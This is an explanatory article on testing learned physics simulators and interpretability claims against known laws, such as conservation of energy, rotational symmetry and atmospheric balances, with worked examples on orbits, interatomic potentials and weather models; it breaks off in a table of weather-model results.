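# Known scientific laws as ground truth for checking what a neural network has learned

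## What it means to check a model against a known law

Researchers train neural networks to predict physical behavior, such as the motion of planets and pendulums or the radar echo of a walking person. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match the data. A network trained to predict how a physical system evolves is called a learned simulator. Training determines what the simulator outputs on data like the training data, but not how it computes those outputs. A network that forecasts orbits accurately may compute gravity internally, or it may rely on some other regularity of those orbits that gives the same predictions.

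In physics and neighbouring sciences, researchers can often check what a neural network has learned because they know the law behind the data. A known law is an equation, a conservation law or a symmetry that scientists have established for the system. Researchers can compare it with the network's outputs, with how the network adapts to new tasks, and with the computation inside. For most other networks, they have no right answer to use in that last comparison, because nobody has an equation for a task like writing a good summary.

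### Why interpretations are hard to mark

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. Its basic difficulty is that many explanations fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, on XOR, the logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every subnetwork, or circuit, and they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed on average 535.8 different readings of its units as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behave like the algorithms' parts. This gave 159 perfect matches,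 with some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000.

Explanations that agree on the available data can disagree in conditions nobody has tried. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only has to predict and to allow control, in which case thousands of rivals do no harm. That view is harder to accept for someone who needs to know how a network will behave in untried conditions.

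The scores that researchers use to judge explanations of a network don't reliably pick the better one. The usual score, faithfulness, measures how close the network's output stays to the original when the signals from everything outside a circuit are replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits from language models by testing which one better reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. Faithfulness gave the higher score to the circuit that did worse on this test in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. They attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components inputs unlike their normal ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that "there is no precise notion of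 a valid interpretation", and the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

One remedy is to build networks whose inner workings are already known. InterpBench, a benchmark that *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends, has 86 partly synthetic transformers (the network design behind today's language models) with known circuits. A known law can instead be used to check networks that learned from data in the ordinary way. It fixes which quantities matter, how they relate, and what the output should be when any one of them changes, but not the arithmetic inside the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which start from different quantities and give identical predictions, and a network could in principle implement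 either one and be right. A known law is therefore more useful for ruling out interpretations than for identifying a single correct one.

### Mechanisms, symmetries and conserved quantities

All these tests try to distinguish a mechanism from a shortcut. A mechanism is the process that generates the data, and it still gives the right result when conditions change. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) treats scientific laws as mechanisms of exceptionally broad scope. A shortcut is a regularity that gives right answers on the training distribution (the range of cases the training data cover) but is not the mechanism. For example, a falling barometer predicts storms well, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

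Many laws have consequences that are easier to check than the law itself. A conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, stays constant as an isolated system evolves. A symmetry is a change to a system that leaves the form of its law the same. For example, if the whole solar system were rotated by 30 degrees, every planet would follow its old path rotated by the same angle, because the law of gravity is the same in every direction.

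Noether (1918), in *Invariant Variation Problems*, proved that symmetries and conservation laws are connected. Her theorem covers systems whose laws follow from a principle of stationary action, meaning that small variations in the path the system takes leave a certain total, the action, unchanged. For every continuous symmetry of the action, some quantity stays constant. For rotation, this quantity is angular momentum, which for a planet is its mass times its distance from the sun times the sideways part of its speed. Energy is conserved when the laws stay the same over time, and momentum is conserved when they are the same everywhere. Only the law needs to have the symmetry, not the object, so a jagged asteroid tumbling through empty space also conserves angular momentum. The theorem came out of a puzzle about energy in general relativity. David Hilbert had asked Noether to help resolve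 it, according to Byers (1998), in *E. Noether's Discovery of the Deep Connection Between Symmetries and Conservation Laws*.

Noether's theorem links a symmetry to a conserved quantity only when the system's motion follows from a suitable action principle. If a thin gas slows a planet down, for example, the law of motion still has no preferred direction, but the planet steadily loses angular momentum because friction doesn't fit such a principle. The rule a trained network learns may not fit one either. A learned simulator could therefore treat all directions alike and still fail to conserve angular momentum, so researchers have to test the symmetry and the conserved quantity separately.

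### A planet with two predictors

A planet moves in a circular orbit, in units where the strength of the sun's gravity (GM), the orbit's radius (r) and the planet's speed (v) are all 1. One lap takes 2π, or about 6.28, units of time. Two quite different procedures predict the planet's next position.

The first follows Kepler. It fits an ellipse to all the past positions (a circle is a special case) and continues along the curve. The second follows Newton. It computes an acceleration towards the sun of GM/r² and needs only the last two positions, a short time Δt apart:

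next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) calls these a Keplerian and a Newtonian world model. A world model is the internal state and rules by which a model represents how its environment works. The two agree on undisturbed orbits, apart from small errors due to the finite time step, so forecasts of such orbits cannot show which one a network has learned.

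Now give the planet a kick that raises its speed by 10 per cent in the direction of travel. At that instant the sun's pull is still 1. Holding a planet on a circle of radius 1 at speed 1.1 would take a pull of 1.1² = 1.21, so the planet swings outward. The size of its new orbit follows from

v² = GM(2/r − 1/a)

where a is the semi-major axis, half the long diameter of the ellipse. With v² = 1.21 and r = 1, 1/a comes to 0.79 and a to about 1.27. The period grows as a to the power 3/2, so a lap now takes about 1.42 times as long, or 8.95 units. At the far end of the new ellipse the planet is at distance 1.53 and moves at speed 0.72. The product of the two is 1.1, just as it was right after the kick, which is conservation of angular momentum at work.

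A predictor that only continues the old curve misses all of this. After 6.28 units, it predicts that the planet is back where it started, while the real planet is more than twice the old orbital radius away from that point. The new path is also an ellipse, so a predictor that discarded the old positions and fitted a new curve would recover after a while, but it still wouldn't connect a change of speed to a change of orbit. For a network trained only on undisturbed orbits, the ellipse is an unusually good shortcut.

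### The tools

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further on a new, usually small dataset, for instance on forces instead of positions. Many functions fit a small dataset, so the one the network learns shows its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some functions over others. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Researchers can use it to check whether the forces a fine-tuned network predicts follow 1/r² or something else.

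The remaining tools work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to read out a quantity while the network stays frozen. The probe's usual score, R², is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input to see what effect they have. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once, so that people can look for meaningful ones without deciding beforehand what to look for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these features are only one of several possible breakdowns.

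### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The network has learned the law" can mean at least four things:

1. The model predicts correctly.
2. The relevant quantity is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations.
3. The model causally uses the quantity: altering it in the activations changes the output in the way that follows from the law.
4. That use holds across the law's domain of validity, the range of conditions over which the law itself holds.

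The planet shows how far apart they are. Both predictors satisfy the first claim until the kick.

A probe can recover force from a network that has not learned the force law. On a circular orbit of radius 1, the acceleration vector is the position vector reversed, so a probe fitted on that orbit will read force perfectly from any network that stores positions, including one that only traces ellipses. The probe becomes informative only when the orbits vary in distance, so that force is no longer a constant multiple of position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when a probe can predict many different quantities from the same activations, its success does not show which of them the model uses.

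A researcher has to intervene to test whether a network uses a quantity it encodes. Suppose the time step is 0.1 and the network applies Newton's rule. Doubling the encoded pull at radius 1 should then move the next position inward by an extra 0.01. If the output doesn't change, the network encodes the quantity without using it, at least in that place. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found this in a network trained on a pendulum, where energy was decodable but had no effect on the predicted next state. A change in the output is, by itself, only weak evidence that the network applies the law. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance, where disturbing a component disturbs the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the disturbance and hide some of its effect. A known law helps because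 it gives the direction and size of the change to expect.

Testing the fourth claim requires out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ systematically from the training data. At distance 3 the pull should be 1/9, and at distance 0.5 it should be 4, whether or not the training set had orbits there. But the test must also stay within the range where the law holds. Newton's law is slightly inaccurate very close to a massive star, so a mismatch there would not count against the network. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) treats representation, use and domain of validity as separate questions in much this way.

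A stronger claim can hold even when a weaker one fails. A network may use a quantity that it stores in a form no linear probe can read. A network that computes the right force at each step can still forecast badly, because small errors add up over a long run.

### Where the programme came from

Machine-learning researchers worried about shortcuts before the current learned simulators existed. They had noticed that networks often score well by exploiting correlations that no longer hold once the data change. Posner and colleagues still count this among the main weaknesses of predictive models in science.

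One early approach was to build the physics in by hand. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning in Oncology* (2026) describes physics-informed neural networks, whose training penalises violations of the governing equation as well as errors on the data. The programmer substitutes the network's output into the equation and trains the network to reduce the amount by which the equation fails to hold. Other designs, such as Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks, build conservation into the architecture. These networks pass a conservation test by design, so passing is little evidence of what they learned from data. Their other internal quantities remain an open question, as do those of networks trained with the equation. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) presents one way to examine networks trained with the equation. It links quantities such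 as mass or damping to particular layers, rescales those layers, and checks whether the matching physical observables change.

The methods for looking inside a network come from other research, which Barez and colleagues trace to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can spread a concept over many units. Probing was popular between 2016 and 2019, mostly for studying grammar, and it found many kinds of information in activations. Work on circuits followed from 2020, and by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Neuroscientists had also found that information can be present in the brain without being used. Hu and colleagues cite the finding that the category of a seen object can be decoded from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

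Kepler's ellipses described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force. Vafa and colleagues based an experiment on this history. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the orbits well but showed little tendency to use Newton's mechanics when they adapted it to new tasks.

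## Testing outputs for conservation and symmetry

The simplest comparisons between a learned simulator and a known law use only the simulator's outputs. A researcher checks whether energy stays constant along a predicted motion, or whether turning the input by 30 degrees turns the output by 30 degrees. The law specifies the correct result exactly, so the researcher doesn't need a more accurate simulation as a reference. This works for isolated mechanical systems and for the forces between atoms. Laws that hold only approximately, such as the balance between wind and pressure in the atmosphere, need tests with a tolerance.

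### Three tests for energy

Take a ball of mass 1 on a spring that pulls it towards the centre of a plane with force (−x, −y). Its energy is ½v² + ½r², where v is its speed and r its distance from the centre. On a circular orbit of radius 1 the speed is 1 and the energy is 1. Now suppose a network has learned this force with a small swirl added:

F = (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x)

The extra part acts at right angles to the spring's pull and is 1 per cent as strong. Someone who scored the network's force predictions would find a 1 per cent error and might well be satisfied.

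One test is to track the energy over a long rollout, a run in which each of the simulator's outputs becomes its next input. If the ball moves anticlockwise, the swirl always pushes it in its direction of travel. A loop of radius 1 has length 2π, so the swirl adds 2π × 0.01, or about 0.063, to an energy of 1. The added energy widens the orbit, and the swirl is stronger further out, so the growth compounds and the energy doubles after about 11 loops. A ball moving clockwise loses energy.

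A researcher can also test the force without a simulation, by choosing a closed path and adding up the work the force would do on the ball along it. A force is conservative if this total is zero for every closed path, because only then does each position have a definite potential energy. For a non-conservative force, the total can depend on the path. The circle of radius 1 gives 0.063, but a straight trip out from the centre and back gives zero, because the swirl acts at right angles to the motion.

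The third test needs no path at all. A conservative force is minus the gradient of a potential energy V, so each derivative of the force is a second derivative of V with the sign changed. The order of differentiation makes no difference, which means that for any two coordinates a and b

dF_a/dR_b = dF_b/dR_a

The matrix of all these derivatives is the force Jacobian, and the condition is that it must be symmetric. For the swirl, dF_x/dy is −0.01 and dF_y/dx is +0.01, so the swirl fails the test at every point. If the Jacobian is symmetric throughout a region without holes, the work around every loop in that region is zero. The region must have no holes because a swirl of strength 1/r around an excluded centre has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere else but still does work of 2π per loop around the centre.

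Energy drift in a rollout can have causes other than the learned force. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists the smoothness of the energy function, the integration method, the time step and the numerical precision. Running the same procedure with the true force shows how much drift the numerical method adds. A system that has friction or exchanges heat with its surroundings has no constant energy to test.

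### Rotating the input

A function is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way: f(Rx) = R f(x), where R is the rotation. To test a force model, a researcher computes both sides of this equation and measures the difference. If the output is a single number, such as energy, rotating the input should not change it.

The swirling force passes this test exactly because it turns the same way at every point, but it adds energy and angular momentum to the ball. The opposite case is a spring that is slightly stiffer in one direction, with force (−x, −1.01y). This force has a potential energy, so the ball's energy in that potential stays constant, but the pull no longer points at the centre, so the angular momentum changes.

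| Learned force | Work per loop of radius 1 | Jacobian | Rotation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff spring (−1.01x, −1.01y) | 0 | symmetric | passes |
| Swirl (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x) | 0.063 | not symmetric | passes |
| Uneven spring (−x, −1.01y) | 0 | symmetric | fails |

All three forces are wrong by at most 1 per cent. The stiff spring passes everything and is still the wrong spring.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, introduced a local version of the rotation test. Rotate the input by a small angle t, compute the output, rotate the output back by t, and see how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

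Lf(x) = d/dt [R(−t) f(R(t)x)] at t = 0

For the uneven spring, this derivative is (−0.01y, −0.01x), which has size 0.01 at radius 1. For the swirl, it is zero. Their local equivariance error is the squared size of the derivative, averaged over the data and divided by the number of outputs. If the derivative is zero at every input and for every axis of rotation, the model is equivariant under large rotations too. Mirror reflections need a separate test, because no series of small rotations produces one. The swirl fails that test because a reflection reverses its direction of rotation.

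The derivative obeys the chain rule, so the total error splits into contributions from each layer. Gruver and colleagues used this to study hundreds of image classifiers, mainly testing symmetry under shifts of the image. They traced many violations to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid reappears as a false coarse pattern. After training, vision transformers often had smaller errors than convolutional networks, even though only the convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards shift symmetry. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses other measures to track rotational symmetry across the layers of two physics models and during training.

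### Accurate forecasts with drifting energy

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured both forecast accuracy and conservation in a trained network to see how much the two can diverge. They tested a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Their simulator was a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random noise into a sample. It generated the change from one state to the next, and they chained these changes into trajectories of 200 steps. To help it conserve energy, they nudged the state after each step towards its starting energy, using a second network whose energy estimates matched the true values almost perfectly.

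| System | Mean squared rollout error | Energy spread in the training simulations | Energy spread in the model's rollouts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the energy within a trajectory. The ratios are less informative than they look because they depend on the simulator's precision as well as on the network. The true energy is exactly constant, so the spread in the training simulations is only numerical error, and a more precise simulator would have made the ratios larger. The pendulum energies in the training data cover a range of about 14, so a spread of 0.023 is roughly 0.2 per cent of that range. The forecast errors would also produce a spread of about this size. A mean squared error of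 0.00034 means a typical error of about 0.018, and errors of that size in angle and speed are enough to shift the energy by a comparable amount.

The rollouts were also short, with 200 steps of 0.005 covering one unit of time, or about half an oscillation for the pendulum and the spring. The experiment shows that this model doesn't conserve energy, even with the nudges, but not how the violation would grow over many oscillations. Bukowski and colleagues ran each condition once.

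They also trained networks to output one number that stays constant along a trajectory. When training included a weak hint of the true energy at the start of each trajectory, a general-purpose network's output matched the energy with an R² of at least 0.996. Without the hint, R² was 0.711 for the projectile and below 0.001 for the other two systems. Being constant isn't enough to identify energy, because any function of the energy is also constant, as is a projectile's horizontal velocity. A simpler model, a weighted sum of candidate terms, included the right terms for the pendulum but at first relied mainly on kinetic energy, with an R² of 0.78. Longer training on more data raised this to 0.9998.

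### Forces between atoms

Chemists and materials scientists run much longer simulations with machine-learned interatomic potentials. These networks predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, using a small fraction of the computation that a quantum-mechanical calculation needs. A conservative model predicts the energy and differentiates it to get the forces, while a direct-force model outputs the forces separately. Direct-force models are two to three times faster, and *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that they sometimes have lower reported errors, perhaps because they can fit forces and energies independently.

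Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested the effects of the shortcut. They trained conservative and direct versions of the same network, PET, on liquid water and compared them with several published models. The average force error was 19.4 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) for the conservative version and 24.8 for the direct one. They measured the asymmetry of the Jacobian by dividing the size of its antisymmetric part by the size of the whole. This ratio is 0 for a conservative force and 0.01 for the swirl. It was 0.004 for the direct PET model, 0.015 for ORB, 0.017 for Equiformer and 0.032 for an older design called SOAP-BPNN.

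Even with an asymmetry of only 0.004, the direct PET model heated the water in a simulation of isolated water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). ORB heated it ten times faster. Useful simulations last a thousand picoseconds or more. With the conservative version, the temperature only fluctuated around its starting value.

The closed-path test gave a different ranking. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti turned and deformed one water molecule, returned it to its starting position, and added up the work. The total was zero to within machine precision for the conservative models. For the direct models it was 15 meV for ORB, 132 for PET, −241 for Equiformer and −410 for SOAP-BPNN. ORB's total was the closest to zero of these four, although its simulation heated much faster than PET's. A nonzero total on one loop proves that a force is not conservative, but one loop is a poor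 way to compare models because it samples only a few directions of motion.

Simulations usually control temperature with a thermostat, which keeps adjusting the atoms' velocities. A strong thermostat acting on each atom held the direct PET model within about 0.1 degrees of the target, but it slowed diffusion about fivefold, which cancelled the gain in speed. A gentler thermostat, acting only on the total kinetic energy, gave the right average temperature for ORB, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. Bigi and his co-authors also tried rescaling the velocities at every step to keep the total energy constant. This guarantees that the simulation passes the drift test, but the energy was still wrongly divided between hydrogen and oxygen.

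Combining the two kinds of force worked much better. They trained one network to output both, used the fast direct forces at every step, and applied a correction from the conservative forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run was only about 20 per cent slower than with direct forces alone. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends this scheme by training a fast direct-force model to imitate a conservative one. Using both kinds of force also helps in training. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) describes starting with direct forces, because they scale better, and then fine-tuning the model to give conservative ones.

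Computing forces by differentiating an energy does not guarantee a stable simulation. In *From Evaluation to Design* (2026), a model with conservative forces still drifted when it used a standard list of each atom's nearest neighbours, because the energy function changes abruptly when one atom replaces another on the list. A smooth version of the list removed the drift. In the models of *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), drift depended mainly on how far training had converged, and little on exactly how interactions fade out at long range. So a drifting simulation is a reason to run the Jacobian test before concluding that the forces are non-conservative.

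### Why broken rotational symmetry was easier to fix

PET does not have rotational symmetry built in either. It learns the symmetry from randomly rotated training examples, which has caused far fewer problems. For *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) trained a conservative PET model on 1,593 configurations of bulk water, then simulated a single molecule in empty space, a situation unlike anything in the training data. The energy stayed constant, but a small false torque slowly changed the direction of the molecule's angular momentum, much as with the uneven spring. In liquid water, which the training data covered, they found no measurable effect on structure or diffusion.

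The error is easy to monitor by rotating the same atoms and comparing the outputs. It is also easy to reduce. Langer and colleagues averaged the predictions over a grid of 36 orientations, including mirror images, which cut the false torque sharply. They also tried applying a random rotation before each step, which takes less computation and keeps the errors from having a preferred direction.

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of an example a network needs to learn each symmetry. The estimate for rotation assumes that the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 ångström and that the relevant neighbours lie within 4 ångström. Covering a sphere of that radius at that resolution takes 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000 rotated copies. This is feasible, especially because large datasets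 already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Mirror symmetry takes one extra copy. Learning that the order of 30 neighbouring atoms doesn't matter would take 30! copies, so nearly all models build that symmetry in.

Adding rotated copies of the training data can help a network learn rotational symmetry, but energy conservation has no equivalent copies to add. Rotational symmetry relates the outputs for two different inputs, whereas conservation relates the derivatives of the force at one input. It requires the force's Jacobian to be symmetric, which means 4,005 separate equalities for a structure with 30 atoms and therefore 90 coordinates. Checking them all during training takes too much computation. There is also no set of transformed inputs over which to average the predictions after training, as there is for rotations. The errors build up differently too. Random rotations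 make orientation errors largely cancel, while the work done by a curl in the force field can accumulate each time the atoms repeat a closed path.

A model that fails these tests slightly can still be useful. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues found that, with enough data, models without these constraints could be faster and more accurate than constrained ones. They consider accurate unconstrained models safe for finding stable structures and computing vibrations, given some simple corrections. The true force is conservative, so a direct-force model's departure from conservation can be no larger than its force error, which makes accuracy very important. In the 2025 tests, under a strict stopping rule, the direct PET model found a stable structure for liquid water in 52 per cent of attempts, against 58 per cent for the conservative version. ORB, which was not trained on that water dataset, found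 one in 9 per cent.

### Certification without reference data

In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) turned this kind of test into a standard suite of fourteen probes. The probes check properties that any true energy function must have, including symmetry, agreement between energy and forces, and the way thermal energy spreads over different vibrations. Each probe converts the deviation d from the exact value into a score of exp(−d/λ), where λ is a fixed scale for that probe, so a perfect model scores 1. They tested 64 published models, all with small reported errors, and the overall scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.01.

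The suite runs the Jacobian test with only a few force evaluations, however many atoms there are. It picks two random directions, u and w, and checks that the change in force along u when the atoms move along w equals the change along w when they move along u. Another probe stretches a single bond and compares the force along it with the change in energy. This probe misses force errors that are purely perpendicular to the bond.

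The direct-force models failed all four of the main consistency probes, with scores of at most 0.21. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of ORB-v3 that share most of their network. On the bond-stretching probe, the direct version scored 0.21 and the conservative one 0.82. The direct models did much better on a time-reversal probe, which runs a simulation forwards, reverses all velocities and checks whether the atoms return to where they started. Non-conservative forces can pass this probe because atoms that gain energy from them on the way out lose it again on the way back.

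A low score doesn't always indicate a practical problem. Two PET models scored 0.000 for rotation, which lowered their overall scores to about 0.1 even though they did well on most other probes. Langer and colleagues had found that the effect of rotation errors on liquid water was negligible. Hänseroth and Dreßler use a scale of 0.001 for symmetry errors, so a deviation of 0.008 is enough for the score to round to zero. Numerical precision also affects the ranking, since models that can run at higher precision have an advantage on the most sensitive probes.

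Their fine-tuning experiment shows that a model can pass a conservation test and still fail in simulation. They adapted a conservative model to molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. Of the three methods they tried, letting all the weights change gave the lowest force error on held-out data, but the model's overall score fell from 0.91 to 0.04. When they used this model to simulate a related sulfur crystal, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. The model had still passed the probes for rotation and conservation at machine precision, because its architecture guarantees both. The damage appeared in other properties, such as three-atom interactions that should fade with distance.

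Hänseroth and Dreßler also scored the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for the force between two atoms. It reached 0.99 overall, although they call it a poor description of any real material. Passing therefore doesn't reveal the mechanism, because a model with the wrong force can also pass. A violation larger than the numerical error does refute the claim that a model obeys the law.

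### Does built-in conservation explain success?

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built conservation into a general simulator. Their network outputs a single number H for each state, and the motion follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

where q stands for the positions and p for the momenta. As the system moves, the two contributions to the change in H cancel, so H stays constant whatever function the network has learned. These networks forecast better than ordinary ones, and energy conservation seemed the obvious reason.

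In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) used simulated pendulums and springs to compare Hamiltonian networks with networks that directly predict the state's rate of change. Among models with equal rollout error, the Hamiltonian ones were no better at conserving the true energy. Adding a training penalty that pushed an ordinary network towards Hamiltonian structure gave no real benefit either.

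It helped to build in the rule that position changes at the rate given by the velocity, so that the network only had to learn the acceleration. An ordinary network with this one addition matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems. The Hamiltonian network still did better on systems described by angles, such as chains of pendulums, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the acceleration. Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones on simulated walking robots, which gain and lose energy through motors and contact with the ground.

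This seems to conflict with the results on water, where conservative forces were decisive. The length of the runs probably explains the difference. Gruver and colleagues prove that if a model's error in the rate of change is at most δ, its energy error after time T is at most T × δ × the steepest slope of the true energy. The bound holds for both kinds of network, and in their tests both networks' energy errors grew roughly in line with it. But a Hamiltonian network's energy error also has a limit that doesn't depend on time. The network keeps its own H constant, so the true energy can change only by as much as the gap between H and the true energy varies from place to place. In a convex region of diameter D, that variation is at most δ × D.

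A ball released at rest at distance 1 on the stiff spring has a true energy of 0.5, which rises to 0.505 at the centre and falls back, however long the simulation runs. On the swirl, an anticlockwise orbit gains energy without limit. The two errors can look alike over a few oscillations, but a molecular simulation runs long enough for the difference to show.

Later work supports the distinction between conserving a learned energy and conserving the correct one. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (2026) shows that a simulation can conserve the learned potential's own energy while the reference energy changes by an amount that depends on the direction of motion. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, trace part of the problem in Hamiltonian networks to the standard networks used for H,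 which tend to learn smooth functions and miss fine detail. They built H from smaller functions, each describing a local interaction, and got more accurate long rollouts and more reliable predictions at energies absent from the training data, although the earlier networks had conserved their learned energy just as strictly.

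## Physics tests on weather and protein models in use

The atmosphere and a protein in a cell both exchange energy with their surroundings, so researchers can't test models of them by checking that energy stays constant. They have to use laws that hold only approximately, or laws that predict how the system responds to a change. People already rely on learned weather and protein models. ECMWF, the European weather centre, put a learned forecasting model into operation in February 2025 (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*). Drug researchers use learned models to predict how small molecules bind to proteins.

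### Two balances in the atmosphere

Meteorologists usually map the air on surfaces of equal pressure. The surface where the pressure is 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, lies roughly 5.5 kilometres up. Its height multiplied by the strength of gravity is the geopotential, Φ. Where the surface slopes, a force pushes the air towards the lower side. The earth's rotation deflects moving air sideways, and away from the equator and the ground the two effects nearly cancel. This geostrophic balance gives the wind from the slope:

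eastward wind = −(1/f) × ∂Φ/∂y and northward wind = (1/f) × ∂Φ/∂x

Here x points east, y points north, and f is the strength of the deflection, about 0.0001 per second at 45 degrees north. If the surface drops 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres towards the North Pole, the formula gives a west wind of about 9.5 metres per second.

Hydrostatic balance is vertical. The pressure in a column of air supports the weight of the air above it, which means that

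∂Φ/∂p = −RT/p

where p is the pressure, R is the gas constant for dry air and T is the temperature with a small correction for moisture. Warm air takes up more room. The layer between 850 and 500 hectopascals is about 4,190 metres thick at a mean temperature of 270 kelvin, and each extra kelvin adds about 15.5 metres. A forecast that warms the layer without thickening it breaks the balance.

Neither balance is exact. The wind departs from its geostrophic value where air speeds up or curves tightly around a storm, and strong thunderstorms disturb the hydrostatic balance. These departures cause much of the change in the weather, so a realistic forecast should contain them.

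### Why accurate forecasts can break the balances

Forecasters usually score a model by its root-mean-square error (RMSE), which they compute for each variable separately from the errors at individual grid points. RMSE does not measure errors in the slope between those points. Suppose a forecast on a 2.5-kilometre grid gets the height of the 500-hectopascal surface wrong by only 10 centimetres, but the error alternates in sign from one grid point to the next. Neighbouring points then have a false height difference of 20 centimetres. The resulting slope is four-fifths as steep as the real slope in the example above, so it adds a false geostrophic wind of 7.6 metres per second. On a 28-kilometre grid, the same errors would add only 0.7 metres per second.

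Training on squared error also favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second is equally likely to arrive at either of two grid points. A forecast that picks one of them has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 metres per second at both points always has a total squared error of 200. The blurred forecast scores better, although it matches neither outcome and contains half the kinetic energy of the real storm.

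A blurred forecast can still satisfy both balances. Both equations are linear, apart from the small moisture correction, so an average of balanced states is also balanced. Small departures from balance tend to cancel in the average, so a blurred forecast can be more balanced than the real atmosphere. Kinetic energy does reveal blurring, because it depends on the square of the wind speed. Researchers measure it as a spectrum, the amount of energy at each length scale.

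### Global forecasts over ten days

Early studies disagreed about how well learned models handle atmospheric physics. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) contrast two 2024 studies in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*. Bonavita concluded that learned models lacked the consistency of physics-based models and reproduced smaller weather features poorly, while Hakim and Masanam found signs that learned models do encode atmospheric dynamics.

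Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, evaluating ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. The comparison included Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi, which learn entirely from data; NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a conventional solver for the large-scale flow; and IFS HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. They used ERA5 as the reference. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and is also the main training data for most learned weather models.

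For each balance, Kasteleyn and colleagues computed the typical mismatch between the two sides of the equation and subtracted the mismatch in ERA5. Zero therefore means that a forecast departs from balance as much as ERA5 does. They also measured effective resolution, the wavelength at which a forecast's kinetic energy falls below half of ERA5's. The results at day ten were:

| | IFS HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
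|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess geostrophic mismatch (m/s) | 0.17 | 1.76 | 2.08 | −0.50 | 28.79 |
| Excess hydrostatic mismatch (m²/s²) | −1.67 | −12.26 | −19.45 | −11.92 | −33.63 |
| Effective resolution (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Drift in dry-air mass (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | no data |
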